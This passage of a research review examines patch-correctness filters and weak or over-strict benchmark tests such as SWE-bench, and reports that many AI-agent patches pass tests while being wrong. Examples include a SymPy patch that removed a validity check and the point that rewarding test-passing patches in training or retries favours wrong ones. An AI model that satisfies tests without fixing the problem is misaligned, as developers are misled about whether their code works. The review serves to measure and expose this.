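Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.35% on 2,274 patches, the highest of the methods they compared. This figure is hard to interpret because the correct and overfitting patches came largely from different sources. Of the 1,169 correct patches, 965 are developers' own fixes, which the researchers added to balance the collection, and only 204 came from repair programs. All 1,105 overfitting patches came from repair programs. A rule that accepted every developer's patch and rejected every other patch would score 91% on this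 collection without assessing correctness.

ComPass does not receive the identity of a patch's author, but the code may reveal whether a developer or a repair program wrote it. In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) scored patches by how much each one edits the code. Developers' patches averaged 41, while correct patches from repair programs averaged about 11. A classifier could therefore do well on the ComPass collection partly by learning what developers' patches look like. The training data for ODS has the same weakness. It consists of 8,299 overfitting patches from repair programs and 2,003 correct patches written by people.

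### What happens when correct patches are rare

Yang and colleagues suspected the usual test collections were too easy. Many of the repair programs that produced the patches in them had been tuned to Defects4J, and most stopped at the first plausible patch they found. Yang and colleagues instead used PraPR, a repair program that edits compiled Java code fast enough to try every patch in its search space. It found 1,988 plausible patches. Two people compared each patch with the developers' fix, and a third helped resolve disagreements. They judged 83 correct, a base rate of 4.2%.

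PATCH-SIM supports only some of the projects, so it could judge only 503 of these patches. It rejected 210 of the 493 wrong patches and 3 of the 10 correct ones, which raised the share of correct patches from 10 in 503 (2.0%) to 7 in 290 (2.4%). In the original sample, it had raised the share from 29 in 139 (21%) to 29 in 77 (38%).

The odds that a patch is correct are the number of correct patches divided by the number of wrong ones. A filter with a false acceptance rate a and a false rejection rate r multiplies these odds by (1 − r)/a. In the original sample, a was 0.44 and r was 0, so PATCH-SIM multiplied the odds by 2.3. On the PraPR patches, a was 0.57 and r was 0.3, so it multiplied them by only 1.2.

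PATCH-SIM made more errors on the PraPR patches than on its original sample, but the patches it accepted were less often correct mainly because a smaller share of the PraPR patches were correct. With its original error rates, it would have kept all 10 correct PraPR patches and about 215 wrong ones, so 4.4% of the accepted patches would have been correct. With its PraPR error rates, it would have raised the share of correct patches in the original sample from 21% to 24%.

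When a smaller share of patches is correct, a filter has to reject a larger share of the wrong ones. Suppose a developer wants at least half of the accepted patches to be correct, and the filter never rejects a correct patch. The filter could then let through at most 26% of the wrong patches in the original sample, but only 2% of the wrong PraPR patches.

Ten correct patches are too few to estimate a false rejection rate precisely, but PATCH-SIM also rejected many correct patches in larger samples. On an earlier collection from 21 repair programs, it rejected 51 of 237 correct patches. Yang and colleagues also ran it on 175 developers' fixes, and it rejected 65 (37%), far more than the 8.2% Xiong and colleagues had found. One of the correct PraPR patches it rejected only changed `>=` to `>` in a condition. With that change, some passing tests continued past a point where they had previously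 triggered an exception, so the sequence of statements they executed changed a lot.

The table shows how each filter changed the share of correct patches. "Anti-patterns" is a list of forbidden edits, such as deleting a control statement. "BERT classifier" is an earlier, simpler method related to ComPass. The number of patches varies because some methods could not process all of them, and the ODS and BERT rows use only the older version of Defects4J.

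| Filter | Patches | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Share correct before | Share correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCH-SIM | Original sample | 62 of 110 | 0 of 29 | 20.9% | 37.7% |
| PATCH-SIM | 21 repair programs | 249 of 641 | 51 of 237 | 27.0% | 32.2% |
| PATCH-SIM | PraPR | 210 of 493 | 3 of 10 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| ODS | 21 repair programs | 620 of 654 | 66 of 248 | 27.5% | 84.3% |
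| ODS | PraPR | 1,034 of 1,263 | 32 of 46 | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| BERT classifier | PraPR | 822 of 1,049 | 15 of 42 | 3.8% | 10.6% |
| Opad with EvoSuite | PraPR | 267 of 1,905 | 2 of 83 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Opad with Randoop | PraPR | 346 of 1,905 | 15 of 83 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Anti-patterns | PraPR | 361 of 1,905 | 28 of 83 | 4.2% | 3.4% |

The share of accepted patches that were correct fell most for ODS, from 84% on the 21-program collection to 6% on the PraPR patches. ODS still rejected most wrong patches, but it also rejected 32 of the 46 correct ones. PraPR usually replaces one variable, constant or method with another of the same type, and most of ODS's features do not capture such a small change. For example, of the 103 plausible patches PraPR produced for the bug Chart-26, ODS accepted 23, only 2 of which were correct. ODS also rejected 44% of developers' own fixes, so a preference for human-written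 code cannot fully explain its errors.

With Randoop's tests, Opad rejected 18% of the wrong patches and 18% of the correct ones, so it did no better than rejecting patches at random. Some of the false rejections occurred because Randoop generates tests from the faulty program, and those tests can include mistaken assumptions in that program. EvoSuite's tests caused fewer false rejections but caught even fewer wrong patches. Yang and colleagues describe Opad as robust because its results changed little between collections, although they acknowledge that it misses most wrong patches.

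Anti-patterns, a list of forbidden kinds of edits, did worse than chance. Some of PraPR's correct patches are crude, such as one that disables part of a condition by adding `false &&`, and the list includes such edits. Anti-patterns had done better on Xiong and colleagues' sample, rejecting 27 wrong patches and only 1 correct one. PATCH-SIM had missed 14 of those 27, so the two methods could complement each other on similar patches.

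Papers on patch assessment often report a filter's precision, the share of its rejections that are right, but this can mislead when most of the patches are wrong. PATCH-SIM's precision on the PraPR patches was 98.6%, only slightly higher than the roughly 98.0% that rejecting patches at random would have given, since 98.0% of those patches were wrong. Opad with Randoop had a precision of 95.8%, exactly the share of wrong patches in its sample.

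Accuracy has a similar problem. ComPass's results imply that it accepts about 11% of wrong patches and rejects about 12% of correct ones. If those rates held for a collection in which only 4.2% of patches were correct, as with PraPR, only about a quarter of the patches it accepted would be correct. This would still be a sixfold improvement, but the experience with ODS is a reason to doubt that the rates would hold.

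### Ranking instead of rejecting

A tool can also rank the patches for each bug for a developer to check in order. Several methods rank patches by how closely they resemble the original code, on the theory that a correct fix usually changes little. Yang and colleagues found that this theory did not hold for the PraPR patches. Bugs with both correct and wrong patches had 9.6 patches on average, so a random order would put the first correct one in about fifth place. The three similarity methods put it between sixth and seventh place on average.

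Ranking patches by "naturalness" worked better. A language model trained on code estimates how probable each piece of the patched code is, and patches with more predictable code rank higher. The first correct patch ranked about fourth on average, so a developer would still read about three wrong patches before reaching it. The developer also would not know in advance which bugs had a correct patch at all.

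### Does filtering fix more bugs?

A filter can raise the share of accepted patches that are correct while reducing the number of bugs that get fixed. It produces an additional fix only when it rejects the wrong patches ahead of a correct one and then accepts the correct one, and it prevents a fix when it rejects a bug's only correct patch.

Suppose a repair program handles 100 bugs. For 40 of them, it finds a single patch, which is correct. For 10, it finds a wrong patch and then a correct one. For the other 50, it finds a single patch, which is wrong. A filter then rejects 60% of wrong patches and 20% of correct ones, judging each patch independently, and a developer sees the first patch it accepts for each bug.

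| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs for which the developer sees a correct patch | 40 | about 37 |
| Bugs for which the developer sees a wrong patch | 60 | 24 |
| Share of the patches shown that are correct | 40% | about 61% |

The filter loses the correct patch for 8 of the 40 bugs where it ranked first, and moves the correct patch into first place for about 5 of the 10 bugs where a wrong one ranked above it. The developer reads far fewer wrong patches but gets fewer working fixes. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much time a wrong patch wastes and how much a missed fix matters.

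A filter could add little to Prophet's standard search, which already put a correct patch first for most of the bugs that had one. Wu and colleagues report a similarly small gain from Opad, which rejected 321 wrong patches in the wider evaluation but led to just one more correctly repaired bug when added to the repair program SPR.

PRISM, a more recent study, evaluates filters both by their verdicts on individual patches and by how many bugs end up with a correct fix. Wu and colleagues report that several filters reduced manual review but discarded correct patches that had been at the top of the list.

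### Which method is better?

All of these comparisons depend on correctness labels, and many patches have none. Researchers often count an unlabelled patch as wrong, or trust the tests. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) proposes checking whether the missing labels could change the winner. The method tries every possible combination of missing labels and finds the smallest and largest difference between the two tools' success rates. The comparison is decided if the same tool wins in every case, and open otherwise.

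Nafis illustrates this with tools A and B, which each choose one patch for each of four bugs:

| Bug | Tool A's patch | Tool B's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Same patch as B | Same patch as A |
| 3 | Unlabelled (a) | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Unlabelled (b) |

Let a equal 1 if tool A's unlabelled patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define b the same way for tool B's. Bug 2 affects both tools equally, so A's lead is (1 + a − b)/4, which could be 0, 25 or 50 percentage points. The comparison is open because the tools might tie. A new test showing that B's patch is wrong would decide it, since A would then lead by at least 25 points, but a test showing that A's patch is wrong would leave it open.

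Testing cannot decide some comparisons, because passing tests does not prove a patch right. Without bug 1, A's lead would be (a − b)/3. Testing could at most show that both unlabelled patches are wrong, which would leave a tie. Showing that one tool is better would require evidence that one of the patches is correct, such as a careful review.

Nafis applied the method to an archive of 55,466 patches that language models had generated for 488 Defects4J bugs. Only 3.9% of the patches lacked a label, but that left 4 of 16 comparisons undecided, including those between the closest competitors. Counting unlabelled patches as wrong would have produced a winner in three of the four. Further evidence later confirmed those three results, but the archive alone could not support them. A rerun of less than an hour settled the remaining comparison by showing that the archive had recorded some correct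 patches as failures. Spending 34.7 hours of computing on tests could not have settled it.

Such recording errors can also favour one model over another. Language models sometimes reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and these copies should pass. On bugs where GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had both produced copies, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. When Nafis reran a set of copies recorded as failures, 68 of the 71 that gave a clear result passed. This test harness had rejected good patches, unlike the faulty ones Qi and colleagues found in 2015, which accepted bad patches.

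The evidence for choosing between patch filters is weaker still. In 2026, Williams and colleagues published a benchmark for overfitting detectors with 169 patches for 50 bugs. Nafis used it to compare 10 pairs of detectors and could not establish which detector was better in any of them. In one pair, the difference could have been anywhere from 11 points in favour of one detector to 42 points in favour of the other. Part of the problem is that 79 patches were labelled "overfitting" without review. Once reviewers had found a correct patch for a bug, the other patches for that bug received the label automatically.

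Several published tools are also hard to try. Nafis could not use ComPass because its download had expired, and its training data included fixes from Defects4J in any case. Another detector, LLM4PatchCorrect, was missing part of its trained model. Nafis ruled out Invalidator, which takes about seven minutes per patch, because it needs the developers' fix. Yang and colleagues found that the scripts for Cache, a classifier, no longer ran.

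## How many test-passing fixes by AI coding agents are wrong or unacceptable?

Most of the evidence so far comes from repair programs that search for patches to C and Java code. For coding agents, the best source is SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks has a reference fix, and many companies and research groups have published the patches their agents submitted. Researchers can therefore use other methods to check the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

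### Running the rest of the project's tests

The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the other test files on the 877 plausible patches from the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. They looked for tests that failed with the agent's patch but passed with the reference fix. They repeated each of these tests 20 times on the reference fix to rule out tests that fail at random, and ignored tests that check only coding style.

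Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test. The failed tests were in files that the developers' fixes did not touch, so the files were already in the repository and the agents could have run them. In one case, an agent had to make Django encode session data in an older format under a certain setting. Its patch failed a test of the existing function that decodes that format, which suggests that the function could not read the patch's output.

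### Looking for differences from the reference fix

Wang and colleagues then searched for faults that the developers' tests would miss. Their differential testing tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the patched code. It gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) the agent's patch, the reference fix and the relevant code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps only tests that pass every time with one and fail at least once with the other.

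PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those 260 had passed all the developers' tests. Two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found no differences on 133 patches from projects they could handle, largely because they often failed to produce any tests. PatchDiff found differences for 56 of the same patches.

A patch can differ from the reference fix and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke something that had worked before, 6 fixed the problem for only some inputs, 3 made harmful changes unrelated to the issue, and 2 contained plain coding errors.

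One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the mathematics library. Creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real. The reference fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. Some of GenProg's patches for libtiff had likewise removed a faulty check instead of repairing it.

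An undecided case came from Matplotlib, a plotting library. Users could not save some figures with pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects, because of an attached object called the canvas. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas when saving a figure, so the loaded figure has none. With the reference fix, the canvas is still available after loading. The issue does not specify whether a loaded figure needs one.

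Wang and colleagues used the sample to estimate how many of the 877 patches were wrong. At the sample's rate of 22 in 77, about 74 of the 260 differing patches would be wrong. The developers' tests caught another 23 that PatchDiff had missed, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of the plausible patches. Removing them would lower the three agents' scores by about 6 percentage points on average. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. The 11% and 31% figures both count a patch as correct if neither check found a problem with it.

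### Tests designed to catch wrong patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, checked many more patches by strengthening the tests for the whole benchmark. They collected the 11,041 plausible patches that the 30 top-ranked agents had submitted by the end of 2025. Their method, also called SWE-ABS, uses GPT-5 in four steps:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference fix and the benchmark's own tests. It then rewrites any test that depends on incidental details of the reference fix, such as the wording of an error message.
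2. SWE-ABS finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the patched code or depend on it. GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that the new tests do not reach.
3. GPT-5 writes variants of the reference fix that still pass the benchmark's tests. Three language models vote on whether each variant is relevant to the issue and whether it does the same thing as the reference fix.
4. For each wrong variant that passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. For each equivalent variant that fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

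The last two steps adapt mutation testing, in which testers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. Adding these steps raised the number of tasks on which the new tests caught at least one patch from 198 to 251, out of 500.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Yu, Cao and colleagues also tried SWE-ABS on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on Pro, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so the harder benchmark did not have better tests.

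Tests based on a reference fix can reject good alternatives, so the team read the new tests for all 500 tasks. They found over-strict tests for 53 tasks and repaired them before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out those 53 tasks would reduce the count to 1,683, or 15.2% of the patches. The team calls 53 in 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks with an over-strict test, which may be quite different from the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

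Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One Django task was to simplify how a database password is passed to another program. The reference fix converts the password to text first, and 25 agents' patches do not. They pass the original test, which uses a text password, but fail a new test that uses a number. The simplification is the only request in the paper's summary of the issue, so these patches are wrong only if Django should accept numbers as passwords. Wang and colleagues left more than twice as many patches undecided as they judged wrong, so the 2,184 rejections may include many similar cases.

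Two members of the SWE-ABS team classified the errors in 100 of the rejected patches. They found 47 with faulty logic and 35 that handled the main case but missed others. Only 14 had simpler faults, such as using the wrong type of value or stopping one step too early.

Agents often write their own tests, but these seldom include a proper reproduction test. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) traced the order of edits in 5,439 patches that added or changed tests. In 52% of them, the agent finished the necessary code changes before writing any of the tests that remained in the patch. The agent's log showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards in only 8.7% of the patches, and a test that has never failed may not be able to detect the fault.

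### How the count depends on the tests

The result depends heavily on the checking method. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, used GPT-4o to write extra tests for the same benchmark. Those tests reject only 105 of the 11,041 patches in the SWE-ABS study, or about 1%. A low count may therefore reflect weak checks as much as good patches.

UTBoost still found clear faults. In one task from seaborn, another plotting library, a function that fits a curve had to handle missing data. The benchmark's test removed values from both variables, x and y. UTBoost added a test with a value missing only from x, and a patch from an IBM agent failed it. The patch discarded missing values from x and y separately, which left two lists of different lengths and caused an error.

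The project also found that the benchmark's log parser, the program that reads the output of each test run and records which tests passed, had misread some test results. The parser was designed for output with a test's name and result on the same line. When a Django test printed its name on one line and a description and result on the next, the parser recorded the description as the name. In one task, patches had to pass a test listed as "Regression for #9362".

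Correcting the parser changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. After the correction, 79 patches that the benchmark had marked as passing failed, even though no new tests had been added. Qi and colleagues had found the same kind of problem in GenProg's test harness ten years earlier.

### Tests that ask for too much

Over-strict tests cause the opposite error by rejecting correct fixes. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one implementation. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not mention. The remaining 7 had other flaws.

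The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of failure. But the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so at least that share has a serious flaw.

OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve, yet newer models pass many of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0%, or 480 of 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82 flawed ones. A model can sometimes guess what the tests require or remember it from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new Django option called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the option's name and roughly when Django had introduced it.

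If a model passes 96% of the tasks, false rejections can have lowered its score by at most 4 percentage points, but false acceptances could have raised it by much more.

OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both kinds of error in the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

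The audit found task descriptions that were misleading, descriptions that left out requirements, tests that were too strict, and tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. The two groups of reviewers differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI-assisted review chose for 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so there may be more problems among them.

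A smaller audit on the LessWrong forum, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that weak tests were the most common fault. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. The audit relied at least partly on Claude's judgment. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, found that SWE-bench Pro's automatic graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Datacurve has a commercial interest in this result, but the result broadly agrees with OpenAI's.

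### Would the project's maintainers accept the patch?

Maintainers, who decide which changes join a project's main code, may reject a correct patch if it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept agents' patches. It recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

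The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR put each patch in a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written it. The maintainers either accepted the patch or asked for changes and gave their main reason.

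The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' own patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers can disagree about small matters, and on average they rated these patches 90% of the way to being ready to merge. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers would also reject about a third of AI patches that were as good as the developers'.

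The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the benchmark score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions. The result was similar when METR counted as accepted any patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being ready.

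METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for this made little difference to the results.

Maintainers rejected patches mainly for not solving the problem, breaking other code, or having poor code quality. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The half of passing patches that were unacceptable therefore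 includes some rejected only for code quality, not for being wrong.

The gap between benchmark scores and adjusted acceptance rates may have widened over time, but the evidence is weak. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the 5% level. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with no widening. The gap widened for Sphinx but appeared to narrow for scikit-learn.

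METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks and might have recognised patches that their project had already merged. But METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the AI patches easier to accept.

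### Do newer models write better patches?

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Some researchers have since studied newer models, but they measured narrower qualities than whether maintainers would accept the fixes.

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, measured how fast patches run. In August 2026 they gave four models 339 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live, a similar benchmark with more recent issues. For the 262 tasks with at least two different passing patches, including the developers' fix, they ran the FAIL_TO_PASS test repeatedly with each patch. The number of instructions executed differed significantly between patches in 42% of these tasks, and running time differed significantly in 35%.

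| Model | Tasks resolved | Running cost compared with the developers' fix | How often its patch was fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 98.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 83.2% | 101.7% | 15.3% |
| GPT 5.6 | 82.0% | 97.5% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.4% | 97.9% | 26.3% |

Peng and colleagues stress that ranking the models by speed nearly reverses their ranking by tasks resolved. This may be a coincidence, since there are only four models and their average speeds differ by only about 4 points. Those differences are also too small to matter for most users, and the tests may not resemble real workloads. Individual patches can still differ a lot in speed. In one task, the fastest of three approaches was more than twice as fast as the slowest. The two slower approaches brought back a large dependency that the developers had deliberately removed, and the benchmark's tests did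 not detect this.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compares older and newer models from the same companies to see whether patch quality improves as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 133 of 300 tasks, compared with 108 for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek V3.2 also resolved 133, compared with 79 for DeepSeek R1. The researchers then compared patches only on tasks that both models in a pair had resolved, so that harder tasks that only the newer model resolved would not distort the result.

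The study used two programs that look for security, reliability and maintenance problems in code, and measured processor time and memory use. The newer models passed more often but showed no consistent improvement on these other measures. Most of the differences in security and reliability warnings were zero, and the newer models used slightly more memory. With only 71 shared tasks for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek, the study could have missed modest changes.

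### Faults that appear later

Some faults matter only when someone builds on the patch. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a module called CronTab work under Python 3. The agent's change and the developers' both passed the tests for that task and the next one, but the agent had fixed only the parts of the module that the tests exercised. In a later task, 8 of 10 tests failed because other parts still used undefined names. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

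This example does not show how often such problems occur. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared agent-written and human-written code across 140 repositories by having models attempt the next request in a project on top of each. The differences were small. One model succeeded on 94.0% of requests with agent-written code and 93.4% with human-written code, well within chance variation. Another did 3.6 points worse with agent-written code (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.6 points). Agent-written code does not seem to make the next change much harder, at least for another agent.

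Researchers can also use later bug fixes to test earlier patches. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) examines pull requests whose defects developers had to repair in a second pull request. An agent attempts the original task and gets credit only if its patch passes both the tests for that task and the tests for the later repair. The repair tests target faults that caused trouble in practice, so they are less open to the objection that their inputs are unrealistic. But the original developers missed these faults too, so a low score would not show that agents are more careless than people.

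### Security fixes

A security patch must stop attacks without breaking normal use. The usual check is to run a known exploit (an input that triggers the flaw) and then the project's tests. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenSC, software for smart cards, that shows why this check can be too weak. The program converts a name into a number and uses it to choose a position in a list. It did not check that the position was within the list, so a bad name could make it write to the wrong part of memory.

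The developers' fix rejects numbers that are too large. A wrong patch in the study rejects every name that the program converts successfully. The patch stops the exploit and passes the project's tests, but the program can no longer create files with valid names.

Sarker and Lahiri look for such patches by comparing the patched program with the original, vulnerable one on inputs that do not crash the original, where a fix should usually leave behaviour unchanged. Their approach raised the share of behaviour-changing patches detected from 6% to 64%, and a version in which a language model proposes inputs to reveal the changes reached 79%. The method needs no reference fix, but it also flags some of the developers' own fixes, because developers sometimes change other behaviour on purpose. The study deliberately combines developers' fixes with 251 patches that change behaviour, so its data cannot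 be used to estimate how often agents produce such patches.

A patch can also stop the known exploit and leave the flaw in place. In the OpenSC example, a patch could reject only the number used in the exploit, and an attacker could choose another number outside the list. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) cites evidence that a model's patch can appear to fix a vulnerability that remains exploitable. Its own experiment counts a patch as successful if it passes the tests based on known exploits, so the experiment cannot measure how often this happens. Sarker and Lahiri's method would not help either, because it compares the patched and vulnerable programs only on inputs that do not trigger the flaw.

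### Wrong, unacceptable and undecidable patches

A patch is wrong if it violates the issue's requirements or breaks behaviour the project relies on, as the SymPy patch did. A patch is unacceptable if maintainers would not merge it as it stands. Unacceptable patches include wrong ones and correct ones that are badly written or needlessly slow. A patch is undecidable if the available evidence does not establish what the program should do, as with the Matplotlib canvas.

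Researchers often can't tell whether a patch is correct, partly because the issues are incomplete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an audit by Wang, Xu and He that found mismatches between the issue and the developers' pull request in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. A maintainer could often resolve the uncertainty by saying what the project wants, but researchers usually have only the written record.

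How a study counts passing patches of uncertain correctness can change its result considerably. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) puts them in a separate "undetermined" group. AI reviewers from two model families both labelled 172 of these patches incorrect, but the patches stayed in the group because no test had shown a failure. Relying on the reviewers' labels would have meant counting all 172 as wrong.

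Wu and colleagues chose not to combine the published rates into one figure because the studies examined different groups of patches in different ways. Wang and colleagues found 22 wrong patches among 77, but all 77 were already known to behave differently from the reference fix. OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of tasks, and METR's 24.2 percentage points is a difference between two success rates. Adding METR's result to the SWE-ABS result would also count many patches twice, because maintainers reject wrong patches as well as badly written ones.

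Even a single rate can look more precise than it is. The 11,041 patches in SWE-ABS cover at most 500 tasks, with up to 30 patches for each, so one new test can reject many patches at once. The Django password test rejected 25, and if that test is unfair, all 25 verdicts are wrong.

The rates are also specific to the models tested. SWE-ABS covers agents submitted by the end of 2025, and METR's newest model is also from 2025. Claude Opus 5 passes about 480 tasks, but neither study can show how many of those it solved correctly.

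## Do more attempts, or training on test results, make wrong fixes more common?

A coding agent can run the tests, discard a patch that fails and try again. Companies also train models by rewarding patches that pass. Both practices select patches by their test results, so both can favour a wrong patch that happens to pass.

### The first patch that passes

Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at a task and submits the first patch that passes the tests. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, s the chance that a correct attempt passes, and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes (the false acceptance rate). After a failure, the agent starts again with the same odds, so the chance that the first passing patch is correct is the share of passing attempts that are correct. This is the earlier formula for accepted patches, with p in place of the base rate b, s in place of 1 − r,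 and f in place of a:

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

Suppose correct patches always pass the tests (s = 1) and 10% of wrong ones do too (f = 0.1). The first passing patch is then correct 91% of the time if half of all attempts are correct (p = 0.5), 53% if 10% are (p = 0.1), and 9% if 1% are (p = 0.01).

The ratio above does not depend on the number of attempts. Retrying makes the agent more likely to submit a patch, but a patch that passes on the twentieth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that with N attempts, the chance of submitting a correct patch is this ratio multiplied by 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the chance that an attempt passes. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of submitting a correct patch approaches the ratio but never exceeds it.

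Across a collection of tasks, retrying makes the submitted patches less reliable. The agent soon finds a passing patch for most easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where most passing patches are wrong. The table below shows this for 500 easy tasks (p = 0.5) and 500 hard ones (p = 0.01), again with s = 1 and f = 0.1.

| Attempts allowed per task | Correct patches submitted | Wrong patches submitted | Share wrong |
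|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 75 | 23% |
| 10 | 486 | 356 | 42% |
| No limit | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Attempts after the tenth add about ten wrong patches for each correct one. Prophet's larger search spaces similarly added few correct patches and many wrong ones.

### How many attempts are worth making?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python functions. They accepted solutions that passed each benchmark's original tests, then checked those solutions against a much larger set of tests. Accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

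They also modelled the harm from accepting a wrong solution. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, they classed 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones. One attempt then gives a correct solution for 56% of tasks, and unlimited attempts raise this only to 72%. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt does more good than harm on average. A third does more harm than good, because by then 97% of the tasks still without an accepted solution are hard.

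In the experiments, when the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the task. These limits are for older models and small tasks, but the ceiling applies to any check that sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

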